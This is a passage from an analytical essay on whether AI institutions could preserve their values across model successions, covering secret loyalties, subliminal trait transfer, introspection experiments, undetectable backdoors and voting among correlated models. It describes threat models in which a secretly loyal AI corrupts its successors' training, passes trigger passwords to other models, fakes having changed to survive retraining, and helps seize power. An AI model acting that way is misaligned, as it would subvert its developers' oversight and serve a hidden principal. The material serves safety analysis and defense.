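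Ten generations are also too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve to the internal measurements. If it held, 45% of the original shift would remain after 100 generations, but that is a long extrapolation from ten points.

### A loyalty that preserves itself

The owl preference weakened because nothing restored it, whereas each corrupted compiler puts Thompson's change back in full. A secret loyalty could pass through training as the owl preference did, but without weakening, since a model that wanted its successors to share its loyalty could adjust their training until they did.

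A secretly loyal model covertly serves an actor that Kwon and colleagues (2026) call its principal in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. Loyalties differ in how many situations activate them and how freely the model can choose its actions. The model's behavior can range from inserting one specific security flaw when given a password to constantly looking for chances to help the principal.

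In Forethought's note on data poisoning, Tom Davidson describes how one such model could corrupt all later ones. In his scenario, an attacker poisons a model's training data to make it secretly loyal to a principal and have it pass that loyalty on to other powerful AIs. Once AI does nearly all the AI research at the company, the loyal model tampers with the development of the next models, which do the same to their successors. Eventually every superintelligent AI at the company has the same loyalty, and together they seize power for the principal. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a similar chain that ends with loyal AIs inside the military.

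In another version, the loyalty stays dormant until an insider puts a password in the company's code or its models' instructions. Models that see the password pass it to other models they work with, until most of them work for the attacker.

The attacker needs access only once. The essay on secretly loyal AIs argues that companies could catch attackers by monitoring what people ask automated researchers to do, because the attacker would have to describe the plan in ordinary language. This monitoring might catch the first corruption, but later successions would require no human request. AIs would already do all the research in a value-enforcing institution, so Davidson's condition about automation would hold from the start.

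The evidence for the separate links is uneven:

| Link in the chain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a model a narrow secret loyalty | Demonstrated in models with up to 32 billion weights |
| Someone gives a model a broad loyalty and it chooses its own actions | Not demonstrated; Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question |
| A trait passes from model to model through unrelated data | Demonstrated for ten generations by Vo and colleagues, with a harmless trait and a shared base |
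| A loyal model deliberately corrupts its successor's training | Conjecture |
| The loyalty lasts through many generations and ends in a seizure of power | Conjecture |

The narrow loyalty in the first row comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. The models encouraged users with extreme views to commit acts that would help one politician. They did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate the loyalty and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations not meant to activate it. Training the loyalty used about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 1,000 examples. The researchers did not test whether the models would try to pass the loyalty on.

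A real attacker would also have to make the loyalty survive ordinary training. The essay on secretly loyal AIs describes a hypothetical attacker who corrupts a model nine months into a year of training. The remaining three months of legitimate training could remove the loyalty unless the model resisted, perhaps by pretending to have changed. Corrupting the model at the end of training would avoid this, but developers keep updating their models after release, and those updates could also remove the loyalty.

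### How small risks add up

Suppose each succession has a probability *p* of producing a corrupted successor, the risk is the same every time, and corruption is permanent. The probability that the line is still sound after *n* successions is:

*S* = (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With a risk of 0.1%, the probability of surviving 100 successions is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. With a risk of 1%, it is only 36.6%. An institution that replaced its AIs once a century would go through 10,000 successions in a million years, and the risks would have to be far smaller:

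| Risk per succession | Still sound after 100 | Still sound after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 0.0045% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90.5% |

Nobody knows how likely a succession is to fail, and an institution would have trouble showing that the risk was as low as 0.001%. Even 100 successions without a failure would be consistent with a risk of almost 3%. Ruling out a risk above 0.001% with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 such successions. Practice runs could supply some of that evidence, but only about attacks the testers had thought of.

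The formula is too pessimistic if a corrupted line can be repaired. Suppose 0.1% of sound AIs have a corrupted successor, but each succession has a 10% chance of repairing a corrupted line. In the long run, the line would be sound about 99% of the time. An accidental trait like the owl preference might fade this way. A secretly loyal AI would try to prevent the repair, and it might do permanent damage before the line was repaired.

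The risk might also fall with experience. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could start out fairly stable and become more so over time. If the risk were 1% at the first succession and halved at each one after that, the line would have about a 98% chance of staying sound forever. If the risk instead levelled off anywhere above zero, some successor would eventually be corrupted.

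### Testing the successor

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AIs have an advantage over human rulers in handling succession. They cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AIs do not age, so an institution would never have to replace them for that reason. It would replace them mainly when it wanted better AIs, and it could test the candidates first.

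In their proposal, the current AIs test the candidate in simulated situations, with more tests for those where disloyalty would do the most harm. For example, the candidate might have a pivotal role in a crisis or notice a colleague behaving suspiciously. As long as the candidate is no more capable than the testers, they should be able to spot any clue it could use to tell that it was in a test, and to understand why a harmful action was harmful.

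Having the current AI test its successor is a good defense against an attacker who has corrupted the successor's training data but not the current AI, because the tester is sound and capable and can take as long as it likes. It is a much weaker defense if the flaw comes from the current AI, because the same flaw could affect the testing. For example, a secretly loyal AI might design both the successor and its test.

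Even sound testers cannot try every input. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. If the testers cannot work out the primes, they cannot show them to the candidate. But the candidate could easily recognise the primes by multiplying them together, and could behave badly only when somebody supplied them. The proposed remedy is to supervise an AI closely whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested. The testers would also look for bad intentions in the candidate's internal computations, if the tools became good enough.

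Testers might search for inherited traits even when they don't know what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, do this by training several students of the same teacher on different tasks. They reason that the teacher's hidden trait should affect every student about equally, while the skills each student learns should vary with the task.

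Suppose four students' weights move along a "trait" direction by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, and along a "skill" direction by 2, 2, 10 and 10. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the average mostly reflects the skill. But the trait's variance is 0.01, while the skill's is 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the trait stands out without anyone having to identify it beforehand. Testers can then exaggerate the trait direction in a model to see what it does, and remove it.

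The method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill, but it always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait. It also assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks, which might not be true for a value-enforcing AI whose successor learned by studying its decisions, since a hidden loyalty could affect those decisions. The loyalty the institution wants to pass on might also be as consistent across students as the one it wants to remove.

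Developers can also reduce what the student inherits. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalized students early in training for moving away from the original model, then gradually relaxed the penalty. When students learned from a teacher's mathematical reasoning, the penalty cut the average rise in their probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Their mathematical accuracy still rose by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty. This works against traits passed on by accident, but an AI determined to corrupt its successor could leave out the penalty.

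### Small steps, or none

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution that wants AIs more capable than its testers should improve them only slightly each time. Several testers with more processing power would then check each decision of the somewhat stronger candidate. Together they might be a match for it even though none of them would be alone.

Small steps make each test easier but require more successions. Suppose one large improvement carries a 10% risk of corruption and the institution divides it into 100 small ones. The small steps are safer only if each has a risk below about 0.105%. Dividing the improvement helps if the risk falls faster than the size of the step, but makes things worse if every new model carries some fixed risk, such as the chance that an attacker gains access to the training equipment.

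Values could also drift in small steps. If each generation compares its successor only with itself, a hundred differences, each too small to worry about, could add up to a large one. The institution could bring back the original AI to judge every candidate, as MacAskill proposes, but the original would understand less and less of what the newest models were doing.

The remaining option is never to improve the AIs, as in the stagnant civilisation that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. The institution would also have to stop everyone else from building better AIs. If it stopped technological progress too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. It would still have to move its AIs to new machines as the old ones wore out, but that only requires copying a file. The institution could check that every bit of the copy matched, as Wheeler did with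 a compiler.

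## Can an altered AI, or anyone inspecting it, tell that it was altered?

Asking an AI whether it has been altered is the simplest check, but can't be relied on, because an attacker who changed the AI's weights may also have chosen its answer.

Self-detection is still possible despite this circularity. An edit can be narrow, as ROME's were, and leave most of the network unchanged, including whatever parts the AI would use to examine itself. If the attacker didn't think about self-examination, the AI might still be able to report the tampering. How likely this is depends on how well AIs can observe their own workings, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

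### Noticing an inserted concept

To get a vector for a concept such as bread, researchers record a model's internal state when the subject is bread and subtract its average state for other subjects. They can then add that vector, *v*, to the states of a running model, as Nadaf did with the directions for a reckless character:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the normal state and *α* sets the strength. A strong enough insertion makes the model talk about bread.

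Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told several of Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might insert a "thought" in this way, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing the insertion and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. An answer counted only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the insertion from its own words. In 100 trials without an insertion, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one.

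Weak insertions usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones left the model too confused to report anything. In one case, Claude denied detecting a thought about the ocean and added that the ocean was calm. Claude also did much worse without a warning, which an AI under attack would not get. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested real awareness of the insertion.

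A model's internal activity may contain more evidence of an inserted concept than its answers show. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers inserted a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the start of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had inserted nothing. After they gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an insertion and 0.8% without one. When they read the model's developing answer layer by layer, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% shortly before the end, and the last two or three layers lowered it again. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B much less accurate, so it is hard to predict which document will help.

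*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this kind of suppression in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Some of the model's features respond to many kinds of disturbance and inhibit a second group of features, called gates, which otherwise make the model answer "no". This circuit appears only after the later stages of training, and experiments on another open model suggest that it comes from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training also seems to suppress detection, since removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. If training can create and suppress these reports, an attacker who controls the training could probably suppress them deliberately.

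It is also unclear how well the models can identify what they detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models. When Qwen3-235B noticed an insertion but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about 75% of the time, regardless of the real concept. Insertions also made it give false answers to other strange questions. In 29% of trials at one setting, it claimed to feel that it had hands. It reported inserted thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it does detect something, but mostly just that something is unusual.

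Models can learn to do this much better. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report insertions. The best one detected 95.5% of insertions of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. But the models recognised only vectors that pointed in directions similar to the training examples. Detection fell to about 1% when the concept vectors were calculated by a sufficiently different statistical method.

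Training models to detect tampering did not help them resist it, either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa inserted vectors that pushed Gemma 2 9B towards particular wrong answers. This worked 14.1% of the time on the original model and 39.6% on the one trained to detect insertions. This may be partly because strong insertions turn the original model's answers into nonsense, while the detection-trained model stays fluent and gives the wrong answer. An AI that noticed tampering would still need someone else to act on its report.

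### Why a permanent change is harder to notice

All these experiments left the model's weights intact. The insertion also usually began partway through the text, so the model had processed the earlier words normally. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection requires the model to judge whether its internal state fits the rest of the context. For example, an inserted thought about bread stands out in an unrelated conversation.

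A permanent change to the weights may remove that contrast. Suppose an internal quantity is normally 2, and the network has learned to predict 2. An insertion that raises it to 5 creates a gap of 3, which the network could detect. If an attacker trains the model until the quantity is always 5, training may also raise the prediction to 5, which would close the gap. A direct edit like ROME's might raise the quantity but leave the prediction at 2, so a crude edit could be easier for the AI to detect than careful retraining. None of these insertion experiments tested this.

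The two kinds of tampering can still have similar effects inside the network. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites earlier work which found that LoRA fine-tuning can act like a vector that is always inserted. The Qwen model in the Pearson-Vogel experiments did about as well when the researchers told it, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently could not tell which kind of change they had made.

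Even an AI that notices an odd action may accept it as its own. In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense and asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's internal states from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. An AI with edited values would be in a similar position, since its actions would match its new intentions.

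Models are also poor at naming the cause of an oddity they do notice. For *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), Cetoli replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing their answers. The replacements made all 19 models less certain about what to write next, but the models stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of their answers. Models that commented on the odd word usually blamed a typo, a joke or the user. One apologised for writing "rowboat" and explained what it had meant to write. The 19 models had at most 72 billion weights each, and Cetoli did not warn them or ask them to look for tampering.

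### Asking a model what it has learned

A model may be able to describe a planted behavior without detecting that it was planted. Bozoukov and colleagues' models could describe habits learned from fine-tuning, and such a report would still be useful to the owner. Backdoors are harder for a model to describe because the behavior appears only when the trigger is present.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted backdoors in two small models and asked each to guess its own trigger. Both scored zero, even with 200 guesses per question. They had learned that the trigger leads to the bad behavior but could not work backwards from the behavior to the trigger. Facts edited with ROME had the same one-way limitation. Adding reversed examples to the training raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, where 1 is a perfect match.

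The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. They added each trigger it guessed to a set of harmful requests and rewarded the guess if the model complied. After some training, the model suddenly began naming the right trigger. This is useful for finding a backdoor, but much of the detection comes from the outside test that scores the guesses. Shen and colleagues also assume that the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do, which the owner of a value-enforcing AI might not know.

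Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a more general method in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of copies of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behavior. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that made every copy describe its behavior when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to another fine-tuned version of the same base model and ask the model what it has learned.

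On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, all trained not to confess, an AI investigator identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter did less well on a model whose hidden goal was to exploit the flaws of an automated scoring system. Training had given that model dozens of habits that served this goal. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits, but the model never stated the goal. A similar tool might reveal some of a secretly loyal AI's odd decisions without revealing whom they served.

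Adapters seem to work better when they have an unaltered model for comparison. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues planted a behavior in the base model before training the adapter. The model reported the behavior in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the same behavior after training the adapter. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines accidental changes in safety among 213 fine-tuned models from a public website. The paper's adapter processes the base model's calculations separately from the changes made by fine-tuning, and it generally gave better reports than an adapter without that separation.

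The adapters can also fail without warning. In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviors in Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and scored the adapter by the percentage of questions for which at least one answer described the real behavior. The score was 100% for a model that put French phrases into its English answers, but 0% for one that switched entirely to French when it saw a trigger. At least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described a behavior it did not have. Changing only the technical settings used to plant the French phrases could reduce the adapter's score from nearly perfect to almost zero.

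Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It detected all seven behaviors and gave about half as many false descriptions. However, it requires the data used to plant the behavior. An attacker who edits the weights directly uses no such data, and one who replaces the whole checkpoint is unlikely to leave it behind.

### Inspection by a sound AI

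An outside inspector avoids the circularity of an AI checking itself, as long as nobody has corrupted the inspector too. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B by filling eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise. The copy could no longer solve any of their mathematics test problems. They then told the original model only that some values in the copy were corrupt, and gave it tools to examine and test the copy. The original found the damaged matrix and repaired it without reading the correct values. The copy's accuracy in mathematics rose from zero to 33%. On image tasks, it reached 83% of the original model's accuracy.

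An undamaged model made the repair, and the damaged copy could hardly have done it, so Fan and colleagues' comparison to a physician who falls ill and treats themself is misleading. The sabotage was also obvious because the noise was 200 times as large as the matrix's normal variation. A subversive edit would leave the copy working well, and the inspector might not know which behavior to test.

A capable AI can sometimes find signs of subversion just by reading a model's weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave frontier models the weights of very small language models and did not let them run any code. OpenAI's Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 attempts, but picked out one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7, probably because fine-tuning had spread small changes across all the weights. It usually could not work out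 what the poisoned models did. With the fine-tuned one, it mostly concluded that somebody had trained the model to stop writing early.

Inspectors do better when they have a copy of the model from before the suspected change. The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the old weights from the new ones and looks for the strongest patterns in the difference, which tend to correspond to newly learned behaviors. Watching for those patterns while the models ran detected a median of 100% of backdoor uses, with few false alarms. The method works only if the earlier copy had not already been tampered with.

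### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography can make some backdoors practically impossible to find, so an inspector who finds nothing can't be sure that a model is unaltered. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the corrupted model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

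The proofs cover two kinds of inspector. A black-box inspector can submit inputs and see the outputs, but cannot look inside the model. To defeat this inspector, the attacker uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Let *h*(*x*) be the honest model's decision. The corrupted model computes:

- the attacker's chosen decision, if *x* contains a valid signature
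- *h*(*x*), otherwise

The attacker can hide the signature in details that barely matter, such as the last digits of the loan amount. An inspector without the key could find a valid signature only by luck. If one input in 2^128 contained one, an inspector who tested a billion random inputs a second for a million years would have about one chance in 10 million billion of finding it. Even an inspector who had seen some triggered inputs could not make new ones. The attacker can also build the backdoor to survive further training.

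This method works on any classifier, but the proof does not cover an inspector who reads the weights and might find the part that checks signatures. Defeating such a white-box inspector is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues managed it only for certain simple learning methods. One of these, called random Fourier features, starts by drawing many random vectors *g*ᵢ and random numbers *b*ᵢ. It turns each input *x* into a list of values:

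cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

Training then gives each value a weight, and the sign of the weighted sum decides between "approve" and "reject". The attacker follows this procedure with the correct data and tampers only with the random draws. They pick a secret vector *s* and draw the *g*ᵢ so that every product *g*ᵢ·*s* is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum therefore changes sign too, and "reject" becomes "approve".

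An inspector who knew *s* could see the pattern immediately, but to anyone else the vectors look like ordinary random ones, even with the whole model, its training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

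The white-box proofs cover random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer, whereas a language model has dozens of layers that training adjusts together. The proofs don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone can hide one this well in a modern language model. They also require the attacker to control the randomness used in training. The owner could prevent that by supplying the random numbers, or by having several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as one server is honest.

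A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training can teach the model that rule from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Choosing a harder rule doesn't help the attacker, because a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

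The defender still has to get the examples. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule from known cases, and a defender who does not suspect a backdoor will not have any. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes to the weights directly, and Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that hides a key this way. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that efficient defense is impossible for any class of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a working program so that its code reveals nothing useful. An attacker with access to the checkpoint may therefore be able to hide things that an attacker with access only to the training data cannot.

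### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gets 15% of questions wrong. Suppose the program works with remainders after division by 100, and a user wants 27 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 60, and asks for 27 + 60, which is 87. The user then asks for 45 − 60, which is −15, or 85 after adding 100. Last, the user asks for 87 + 85, which is 172, or 72 after subtracting 100. This is the correct answer to 27 + 45, but the user never asked that question, so an attacker who had corrupted the program's answer to it would have gained nothing.

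If the errors are scattered at random, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.614). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely. The method does not involve looking for the corrupted answers, so being undetectable does not protect a backdoor.

The defense works because addition connects the answer to one question with the answers to many others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as a shallow decision tree. It assumes that the model is accurate on most inputs and that the correct answers have this structure, but it doesn't require trusting whoever trained the model.

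For tasks without a known structure, the 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input, which may disrupt a trigger. The owner has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

A value-enforcing AI would face questions with much less structure than addition. Nobody knows how to work out whether a new device counts as a banned weapon by combining the AI's answers about other, randomly chosen devices. The method could protect some of the calculations the AI relies on, but no one knows how to apply it to the AI's interpretation of its constitution.

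## How much protection do copies and voting give?

An owner who can't tell whether someone has altered an AI can run several copies and compare their answers. This works very well against random damage, which rarely hits most copies in the same way, but much less well against an attacker, who can look for something all the copies share.

### Storing data so that it survives damage

The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. A computer stores a 1 as 111 and reads it back by majority vote, so one flipped bit does no harm. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies.

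Protecting four bits against any single flip by repetition takes 12 bits, but a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 does it with seven, the four original bits plus three check bits. Codes for longer messages are even more efficient. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows that a long enough message can be stored with as low an error rate as its owner wants while taking up only a fixed multiple of its original space. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* relies on this for its claim that people could store their values without loss.

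The computer has to repair the data regularly, before too many errors build up in one block. Error correction restores the last version stored, whether or not it was the right one. If an attacker overwrites a file through the normal process, the computer calculates check bits for the new contents and protects the new contents instead of the original. Detecting the substitution requires other tools, such as digital signatures.

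### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Protecting stored data does not prevent errors in calculation, such as those made by faulty processors at Google and Meta. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) showed how small errors ruin a long calculation and how to prevent this.

One of his examples is a memory that keeps a single bit by passing it repeatedly through the same faulty part. If the part reverses the bit with probability *ε* each time, the chance that the bit is still right after *s* passes is:

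½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)*ˢ*

With an error rate of 0.1%, the bit is right 57% of the time after 1,000 passes and is practically no better than chance after 5,000.

An obvious remedy is to build three machines and add a part that takes the majority of their outputs. But the voting part can fail too. If each machine is wrong with probability *η* and the voting part fails with probability *ε*, all independently, the final answer is wrong with probability:

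*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If each of the three machines has an error rate (*η*) of 5% and the component that counts their votes has an error rate (*ε*) of 0.5%, voting reduces the overall error rate from 5% to 1.2%. Even if all three machines were perfect, the answer would still be wrong 0.5% of the time, because the vote-counting component produces the final answer.

Von Neumann got around this by replacing every wire in the machine with a bundle of wires that carry the same message, and every part with many parts working side by side. If at least 93% of a bundle's wires are on, the bundle means "yes". If at most 7% are on, it means "no". Each calculation adds some errors, so another layer of parts then shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which pushes a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on. No single part decides the result. For parts that fail 0.5% of the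 time, von Neumann estimated:

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that a step fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 2.8 in 10 billion billion |

Doubling the bundles from 10,000 wires to 20,000 cuts each step's chance of failing by a factor of nearly 600 million, so the machine can perform nearly 600 million times as many steps at the same overall risk. For a machine to perform *w* steps reliably, each step's chance of failing must be well below 1/*w*. Because that chance falls exponentially as the bundles grow, the hardware for each step has to grow only in proportion to log *w*.

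This would help keep a machine running for a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a simpler version, in which several computers perform each part of a calculation and pass the most common result to the next part. They add that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that few applications need this.

The result holds only if each part fails less than about 1.1% of the time, since above that rate no bundle is large enough, and if the parts fail independently of one another. Von Neumann assumed independence for simplicity but acknowledged that it was unrealistic.

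### How a shared failure limits a vote

The same condition applies when whole AIs vote. Suppose three copies of an AI vote on whether to approve an update, and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, which happens about 0.001% of the time.

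Now add a common-cause failure, meaning one event or flaw that makes several supposedly independent copies fail together. If it affects all the copies and has a probability of 0.1%, the vote's failure rate is 0.1% plus 99.9% of the rate without it:

| Copies | Independent failures only | With a 0.1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

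A million copies would still fail 0.1% of the time. Copies beyond the first few add almost no protection, and the owner would do better to work on the cause of failure that all the copies share.

Copies can also share a weakness without always failing together. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that as the number of copies grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of cases that each copy is more likely than not to get wrong, plus half the share where each copy has even odds. Suppose each copy is wrong 60% of the time on one difficult case in 100 and 0.4% of the time on the rest, for an overall error rate of about 1%. A vote among a very large number of copies almost never fails on the ordinary cases but almost always fails on the difficult one, so its error rate is also about 1%, no better than a single copy's.

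Accidents seldom affect all the copies if the owner keeps them far apart. An earthquake may destroy one data centre, but the owner will notice and can use a copy from another to replace what was lost. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy an institution that stored everything it needed in many places.

An intelligent attacker can weaken this protection by choosing a cause of failure that the copies share. Copies with identical weights share any backdoor, so a trigger that works on one works on all of them. Chips of the same design may contain the same malicious circuit. A single update server can send every copy the same corrupted checkpoint. An attacker might also leave the AIs alone and replace the software that counts their votes. Like the last part in von Neumann's design, that software can make the final result wrong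 even when every copy works correctly.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each of five copies with entirely separate protection. The chance of corrupting at least three is under 1%. If all five get their updates from one server that the attacker has a 10% chance of taking over, the chance of corrupting them all is at least 10%.

Formation Research, a group that wants to prevent undesirable lock-ins, suggests adding random noise to a locked-in AI's weights while it runs, to make its control less stable. Voting among copies easily corrects noise in a few of them, so the noise would have to reach most of the copies.

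### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

If identical copies share their flaws, an owner could have several teams build the same system separately and put the systems' outputs to a vote, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions built this way fail independently.

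Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and every program was right more than 99% of the time.

But two or more programs failed the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual error rates, this would have happened about 126 times. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programs from the two universities shared faults, so a shared teacher was not the explanation.

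Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that voting is less reliable than people calculate when they assume that failures are independent, not that it is useless. They suspected that people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

AI programmers also make the same mistakes as one another. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents from several companies and got 48 programs that passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the specification asked for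 the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group. Much of that gain probably came from outvoting one very bad program that had caused more than half of all individual failures. But some groups failed 419 tests because at least two members failed on the same ones.

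Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30%. Using different models therefore helped, but the failures of two programs written by different companies' models were still far from independent.

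### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A value-enforcing AI would spend much of its time making judgments rather than writing programs, so it also matters whether models give the same wrong answers to questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

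That could be a bad sign for an institution hoping to get independent opinions from very capable AIs. But more accurate models make fewer errors, so they may still be wrong together less often than weaker models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models with the right answer were often outvoted.

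Voting cannot produce the right answer when every voter is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%. Questions that every model missed almost disappeared on a multiple-choice science test, so 5% is not a general minimum error rate for AI voting.

Choosing models that work differently may reduce the overlap. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models' answers follow similar patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space. On unrelated tests, both the most similar and the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half as large for the most different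 pairs.

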